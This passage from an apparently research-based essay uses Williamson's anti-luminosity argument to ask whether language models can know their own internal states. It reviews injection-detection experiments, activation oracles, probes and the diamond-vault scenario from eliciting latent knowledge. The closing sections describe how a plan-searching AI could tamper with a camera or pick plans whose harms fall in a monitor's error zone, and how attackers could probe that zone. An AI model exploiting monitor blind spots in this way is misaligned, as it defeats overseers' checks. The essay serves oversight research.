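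Another version of the test uses the direction along which the activations vary most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the lists of numbers that represent the input words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers generally predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Singh and colleagues found much the same in a related test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model predicts how strongly its activations favour a fact it has learned over a false claim in the prompt. With Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that saw only the names involved was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model.

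So the original results don't show that models have privileged access, but luminosity doesn't require it. If a model could always work out its state by reading its input, as anyone else could, the state would still be luminous for it. The shuffled test is more relevant, because the model had to learn about a direction it couldn't infer from the meaning of the text, and it mostly failed. But a probe trained on shuffled labels may pick out a direction that plays almost no part in the model's processing, and we would hardly expect a person to report something like that about her brain.

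Singh and colleagues leave open whether models can introspect. They say developers could probably train models to tell injections from odd prompts. They conclude that behaviour alone can't settle the question, and that researchers also need to find a separate process inside the model that monitors the others.

### How a model comes to answer no

Macar and colleagues offer the best reply so far, because they looked for the mechanism. In Gemma, they found groups of features, patterns of activity that they could identify and switch on or off. Some of these features, which they call "gates", are in later layers and push the model towards answering no. The gates are most active when there is no injection, so the model's default answer is no.

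In the layers just after an injection, a very large number of other features become more active as the injection gets stronger, each responding more to some kinds of concept than to others. Together they suppress the gates, and when the gates are weak enough, the model can answer yes. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate levels into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

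The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both the resulting vector and its reverse. If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, reversing a vector that triggers detection should prevent detection. The result therefore makes it less likely that the model is just biased towards answering yes.

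The mechanism also helps explain why Gemma misses some concepts entirely. Injecting "monuments", which Gemma never detected, suppresses the main gate, but less than injecting "trees" does, and not enough to overcome the default response.

Gemma's default of answering no comes from training. Before its developers trained it to be an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Later training removed the false alarms, but it also seems to have made the model too ready to answer no. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

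In another experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts they hadn't used in training, the vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it carries no information about which trials contain one. That information must already have been in the network, which was failing to use it.

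Singh and colleagues welcome this work but say it doesn't answer their question, because the features might detect anything unusual in the network, including the effects of an odd prompt, without specifically monitoring the model's own states. That is a fair criticism of the claim that Gemma introspects in a strong sense. It matters less for whether Gemma knows that it carries an injection, which depends on whether its reports are safely correct. Even critics of the introspection claim can accept the finding that matters most here, that many of Gemma's misses are due to a high threshold for answering yes.

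### Failures of access and of reporting

A model can fail to report a state because information about it never reaches the part of the model that produces the answer, or because the information gets there and the model still answers no. Training could help with either problem, but in different ways.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) changed something inside each of eight open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The models scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the size of the change, a probe on the same activations detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. By the last layer before the answer, the probe made no errors on trials it hadn't seen in training.

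The probe's success doesn't prove that the models had any access to this information. But Ferrara also tested a model trained to make this kind of report. It correctly classified all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without one, even though the directions tested were absent from its training. The ordinary models lacked a connection between the state and the report, and developers could create one through training.

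Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ordinary models, gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. Its stated confidence in that answer was lower when he had changed something, and the difference was large enough to score 0.647. So some information about the change reached its reports, but never enough to alter the answer. This looks like the effect of a sharp cut-off in the wrong place, which can also make a model answer yes to every question about validity.

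Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, separated failures of access from failures of reporting more directly. They asked models that can process images what they saw, whether they had an injected thought and what the thought was. Shown a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected and correctly named 34.7% of injected concepts without claiming to see them. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept 3.3% of the time, so the injection alone didn't account for the result.

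Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced the success rate to zero. The researchers then added a direction at layer 45 that pushes the model towards reporting injections, and the rate rose to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Since the added direction carried no information about which concept they had injected, the model must already have had that information and failed to report it.

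The same remedy didn't work with a different introduction to the task. The model answered yes more often, but it rarely named the right concept as a thought, and in about half the trials it reported seeing the concept in the grey image. Information about the concept had affected its answer, but the model wrongly attributed it to the image.

Stronger injections made this mistake more common. At a strength of 0.1, measured as a share of the length of the model's activations, Gemma never claimed to see the injected concept. At 0.2 it did so in 22.7% of trials, and at 0.4 in 51%. If the failures were due to the boundary, they should have become rarer as the strength increased. Showing something unrelated to the injection in the image also reduced detection, from 44.7% to 15.3% at the same injection strength.

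Most failures in these experiments therefore occur farther from the boundary than the anti-luminosity argument predicts. They still show that the states aren't luminous for these models as they are now. A model that can detect silk only after someone retrains it or alters its activations is not already in a position to know about silk. But this is because of how developers built and trained the model, which they may be able to change. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, it caught nearly all the stronger ones but still missed the weakest.

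The figures could also be out of date, since none of the models in these experiments is still at the frontier. In Lindsey's comparison, the two most capable models did best, but capability did not reliably predict performance among the others, so we can't safely predict how newer models would do. If they do much better, their remaining misses should lie closer to the boundary, but the anti-luminosity argument gives no reason to expect those misses to disappear.

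### An experiment to separate them

To find out how much of a model's ignorance is due to the boundary, researchers would have to vary the strength of one injection in small steps and see where the model makes errors. Suppose they tell Gemma to answer yes if it carries an injection of silk with a strength of 1 or more, and give it worked examples in the prompt. They then test it at strengths from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.01, with many slightly different wordings at each step.

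If Gemma's wrong answers all occur at injection strengths between 0.9 and 1.1, the anti-luminosity argument can explain them. If Gemma still answers no in a third of trials at strength 3, the argument can't explain those errors, because a slightly weaker injection would still be far above the boundary at 1. The researchers would also have to record how often the answers were incoherent, so that they didn't count disruption caused by the injection as a lack of self-knowledge.

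Researchers could trace the cause of the errors at strength 3 by taking two more measurements in each trial: the output of a probe trained on the same variety of wordings, and how strongly the middle layers favour "yes". If even the best probe fails, the injection may leave too little trace for anything in the network to use. If the probe succeeds but the middle layers don't favour "yes", the information is probably not reaching the model's judgment about itself. If the middle layers do favour "yes" but the model answers "no", the error is in the reporting.

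The researchers would then train the model on other concepts and repeat the test with silk. If the errors at strength 3 are failures of access or reporting, training should remove most of them. It might also narrow the range of errors around strength 1 from 0.9–1.1 to perhaps 0.98–1.02. If the argument is right, some gap will remain as long as the model's confidence changes gradually around strength 1.

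The same approach would work for states that arise without an injection. In Ji-An and colleagues' test, each sentence has a score, and its label depends on which side of a dividing line the score falls on. Researchers could sort the model's wrong answers by how far each score is from that line. Williamson's argument would explain errors that cluster around the line, but not errors spread evenly across all the scores.

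## What a model's self-reports can be expected to reveal

Suppose training removed every miss far from the boundary, so that Gemma detected silk as easily as garlic. If the anti-luminosity argument is right, it would still miss some injections just above the boundary. How much those misses matter depends on what developers want self-reports for. They mostly want to learn things that nobody can see from outside, and the best-known statement of that aim does not require a model to always know its internal states.

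### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond in it. The AI searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict such a video accurately, the AI has to work out that the tampering will happen, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, and eliciting latent knowledge means getting it to tell us.

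An obvious method is to train the model on questions about easy situations, where people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But two ways of answering fit that training equally well. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers as long as people can tell what is going on. If the diamond is gone but tampering makes the video show it in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training data make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

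A human simulator can be wrong about a diamond that left the building hours ago, so this failure isn't confined to borderline cases. The problem is still unsolved. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 models to test methods that learn from easy examples or from no labels at all. They added realistic difficulties, such as training data with few or no examples of the failure that developers want to catch. No method performed reliably under these difficulties. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up which side a statement favoured, although the prompt was about whether it was true.

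### What "always" asks for

In the earlier example, an activation runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and the internal reading can be off by up to 0.2. We now assume that the model represents the diamond as gone when the activation is at least 5. A model that answers yes to everything never misses this state, so we must hope that an honest model answers yes whenever the state occurs and never otherwise.

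Suppose a model always said yes when it was in a given state and no when it wasn't. None of its yes answers could easily have been false, so by belief-safety, the working standard for knowledge, the model would know it was in the state whenever it was. The state would then be luminous. Anyone who expects an honest model always to report what it represents is therefore expecting luminosity, at least by that standard.

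A model might still report its states when they are not near the boundary. The earlier cut-off of 5.2 achieves this, and the anti-luminosity argument gives no reason to think that a model can't do it.

Christiano and colleagues require only that a solution never give an answer that the model "unambiguously" knows is worse than another. They set borderline cases aside. In one of their examples, someone replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time over a minute. It may be ambiguous whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to answer that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. So a developer can sometimes avoid a borderline case by asking a better question, such as whether anything has happened to the chair.

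Asking a question with a clear answer doesn't always avoid border cases, because some come from the model rather than the question. A diamond has either been stolen from a vault or it hasn't, but a model with weak evidence may represent the theft only faintly. The probability it assigns to the theft can rise gradually past 50%.

### Ranges, "unclear" and stricter cut-offs

A developer could ask the model for a number instead of a yes or no, but an exact number is harder to know. If the model reports that its activation is 5.00, the report would be false at 4.99 or 5.01. The model's reading of its activation can't distinguish these values from 5.00, so the report could be correct only by luck.

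A model does better to report a range. If the reading is 5.10, the activation must be between 4.90 and 5.30, and a model that reports this range is right. Like the owner of Merlo's weather station, it always knows something fairly specific. But the range varies with the reading and doesn't always establish whether the activation is at least 5. When the activation is 5.00, the model may report 5.00 to 5.40, which establishes this, or 4.80 to 5.20, which doesn't.

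As with the bakery reviews, the model could avoid false answers by saying yes if the reading is at least 5.2, no if it is below 4.8, and "unclear" in between. However, the unclear range has boundaries too. If "unclear" means that the activation is within 0.2 of 5, the model will sometimes fail to report this, because an activation of 5.15 can give a reading of 5.30, which leads the model to answer yes.

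Perhaps "unclear" should mean only that the reading doesn't settle the matter. The model's answer then depends on how accurately it detects its own reading. Suppose it can be off by 0.05. An activation of 4.99 can give a reading of 5.19, which the model may detect as 5.24, and it will then answer yes falsely. Raising the cut-off to 5.25 prevents this but widens the unclear zone.

The third answer, "unclear", is still useful because it makes mistakes less serious. If a model confuses "yes" with "unclear", the developer may have to check the vault again, but if it confuses "yes" with "no", she may lose the diamond. Models have to give the third answer in the right cases, though. Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions, which should have received middling scores for truth, with solutions to maths problems. The methods' scores were often at least as confident for the opinions as for the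 maths, and one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

A stricter cut-off reduces false reports but makes the model miss the state more often. Real errors seldom have a fixed limit, so suppose instead that they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a cut-off of 5, the model wrongly says yes at 4.90 about 16% of the time and misses the state at 5.10 equally often. Raising the cut-off to 5.2 reduces the false reports at 4.90 to about one in 740 but increases the misses at 5.10 to 84%.

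Someone guarding a diamond may prefer to lower the cut-off instead. If the error is never more than 0.2, a cut-off of 4.8 guarantees a yes whenever the activation is at least 5, but it also makes false alarms possible from 4.60 to 4.99. So a model can report a state every time it occurs if we allow false alarms. This is consistent with Williamson's argument, because a yes at 5.00 isn't knowledge when the model could easily have given the same answer at 4.99. The accurate reading of such a yes is "the activation is at least 4.6", which is true whenever the model says yes and may be good enough for a burglar alarm.

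### Reading the state from outside

Developers can read a model's internal state without relying on its self-reports, either by using a probe or by training another language model to describe the activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took activations from one model and fed them to a specially trained copy of it, along with a question in plain English. In one test, the first model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The trained copy named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations.

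Karvonen and colleagues add each activation vector *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from many sources, but it discards the length of *v*. If researchers gave the oracle only the difference that an injection makes at the layer where they add it, the oracle would receive the same input for an injection of strength 2 as for one of strength 1. It can estimate strength only when the injection is mixed with other activations, because a stronger injection then changes the direction of the combined vector more.

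An oracle can also base its answers on the text a model is processing rather than on the model's internal state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model logic puzzles, some with a key fact missing, and took activations from passages that were identical in both kinds of puzzle. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, so it seems to have relied mostly on the words and very little on the model's state. In another test, almost half of its answers were too vague to be useful.

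The oracle did much better on something close to a gradual series. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards talking like a pirate, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the model's text had barely changed, and another model that read only the text detected nothing, but the oracle described thoughts about the mysteries of the sea. By 0.5 the model was greeting people with "Ahoy, matey!", and by 1 it produced only a string of fours. So an outside reader such as the oracle can detect a model's state before it appears in its text, though this one example doesn't show how often the oracle would be wrong at each strength.

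The repairs for self-reports also work for outside readers, where researchers have measured their effects. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles often answer no to every question. When they asked an oracle whether a model was just telling the user what he wanted to hear, the oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But when they ranked cases by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no", a random positive case came above a random negative one 83% of the time. The graded answer held information that the yes or no had lost. Jakkli and colleagues got only 55% to 60% on the same ranking measure in a small test of their own, so a badly placed cut-off may not be the only problem.

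Bauer and colleagues also tried something like an "unclear" answer by asking an oracle for the secret word ten times and keeping its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still got an answer. Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would give about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 correct and 534 wrong.

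It is less certain whether the outside reader needs to be a copy of the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates particular features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and its close relatives did just as well. Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. A much larger Llama model scored 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two Llama models' activations. The improvement fits Singh and colleagues' explanation for such results, which is that a model is simply built to work with its own format of activations.

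Studies of ordinary explanations disagree too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage when two small models each learned to predict themselves and each other from the same data. If the advantage of self-reports is small or absent, developers lose little by reading a model's state from outside.

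A probe can pick up information that the model ignores, so researchers have to check that the model uses what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one test, which is to subtract the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably using the information, but if it doesn't, the model may still have been using another copy of it.

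To catch a dangerous state, it can be enough that the state is present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that detected when a model with a hidden harmful policy was about to follow it, and ranked such cases above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. The two kinds of case may have been so easy to separate because their activations lay far apart, as we should expect when a state is far from its boundary. We can't infer from this result how well the probe would work on cases closer to the boundary.

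Like the model, an outside reader of its internal states has a margin for error, but developers can measure it. They can inject a concept at known strengths, count the reader's mistakes at each strength, and publish the error rates with its results, as Barez and colleagues recommend for automated tools. Developers can measure errors in self-reports the same way, but those reports also change with the wording of the question. When a state arises without an injection, developers don't set its strength, so they need an independent standard to check the reader against.

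### Does measuring the error change the argument?

In *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, De Florio and Fano (2020) find Williamson's argument compelling for everyday self-knowledge but claim that it fails in science, where researchers measure and state their errors.

They first replace the woman on the cold morning with an experiment repeated many times on many people. A moment counts as cold if most people judge it cold most of the time, and as not cold if most judge the opposite. An exact tie gets no label, but every other moment gets exactly one, so they conclude that there is no longer a buffer zone around the boundary.

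This makes the boundary exact, but experimenters still have to estimate it from a sample. When the true share is close to 50%, they can easily get the wrong result, as could the model that answered a question 1,000 times to check its own belief.

Their second argument concerns knowing that one knows, and the chain of reasoning that led Mr Magoo to a false conclusion about his tree. A scientist's result always has the form *n* ± *j*, where *j* is the instrument's error. Suppose a rod measures to within one centimetre. If the experimenter knows that she knows that a stick isn't 0 ± 1 cm long, she can conclude that it isn't 1 cm long. To take the next step, she would need another result with an error, such as that the stick isn't 1 ± 1 cm long. The chain stops because she has only a conclusion about an exact length.

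De Florio and Fano may well be right about this, for much the same reason Sharon and Spectre gave. Someone who reads a clear digital display and knows its error can often know that she knows. She can't always know this, because she has to estimate the error, and her estimate could be slightly too small.

But luminosity can fail without a chain. If an activation of exactly 5.00 gives a probe reading of 5.10, researchers who know that the error is ± 0.2 still don't know that the activation is at least 5, because it could be as low as 4.90. Stating the error quantifies the margin but doesn't remove it. De Florio and Fano accept something like this, since they deny having shown that anything in science is luminous.

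Measuring the error lets researchers reduce it. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts random error to a tenth of its size, but a deterministic probe gives the same reading every time it gets the same activations. Researchers can get different readings from a language model by varying the wording of the prompt, but this may also change the model's state. And if the probe always reads 0.1 too high, averaging won't remove that error.

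### When a thin zone matters

Nobody seems to have measured how often the states of deployed models fall near a cut-off that matters, so the reasoning below uses invented numbers.

The zone has little effect on how reliable a single report is. If 1% of cases fall within it and the model gets half of those wrong, the zone accounts for one wrong report in 200. The wider failures in current models are far more common. Mistakes near the boundary also tend to be mild, because an injection just above the cut-off has almost the same effects as one just below it.

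The zone matters more when a conclusion depends on many states. Suppose a plan for the vault is safe only if all of the vault's 100 sensors keep working, and the model represents each sensor separately. If each representation has an independent 1% chance of falling in the zone, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A model that answers "unclear" whenever any part of a plan is unclear would then do so for most such plans.

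Even perfect reports can mislead when developers combine them. Suppose developers tell the model to flag any step with at least a 1% chance of disabling the camera, and a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9% chance of doing so. The model correctly flags none of them, yet the plan has about a 60% chance of disabling the camera. Developers can avoid this by asking about the whole plan, provided the model has worked out the plan's overall risk.

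Selection is probably the greater danger. The AI in the vault searches for plans that seem good, and if developers use the model's report as a check, it will search for plans that also pass the check. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves a theft that falls in the zone and goes unreported. A plan picked at random would rarely be one of these, but a search through a million plans would find about 1,000 of them, and the AI could easily choose one if tampering makes the video look better. An attacker who tries many prompts can exploit the zone in the same way.

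A search can also find errors much larger than the usual ones. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of them are smaller than 0.2, but among a million plans the largest underestimate is likely to be nearly 0.5. A theft that registers at 5.4, well above the boundary of 5, could then give a reading below it. Developers who had measured the error only on ordinary plans would have no warning of this.

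Developers could refuse any plan for which the answer is "yes" or "unclear". Christiano and colleagues give some support for this when they remark that if it is ever ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. But the search would then favour plans that only just get a "no", so developers would have to set the cut-off for a "no" using the errors on plans that the search selects. In this example, they would have to lower it from 4.8 to about 4.5.
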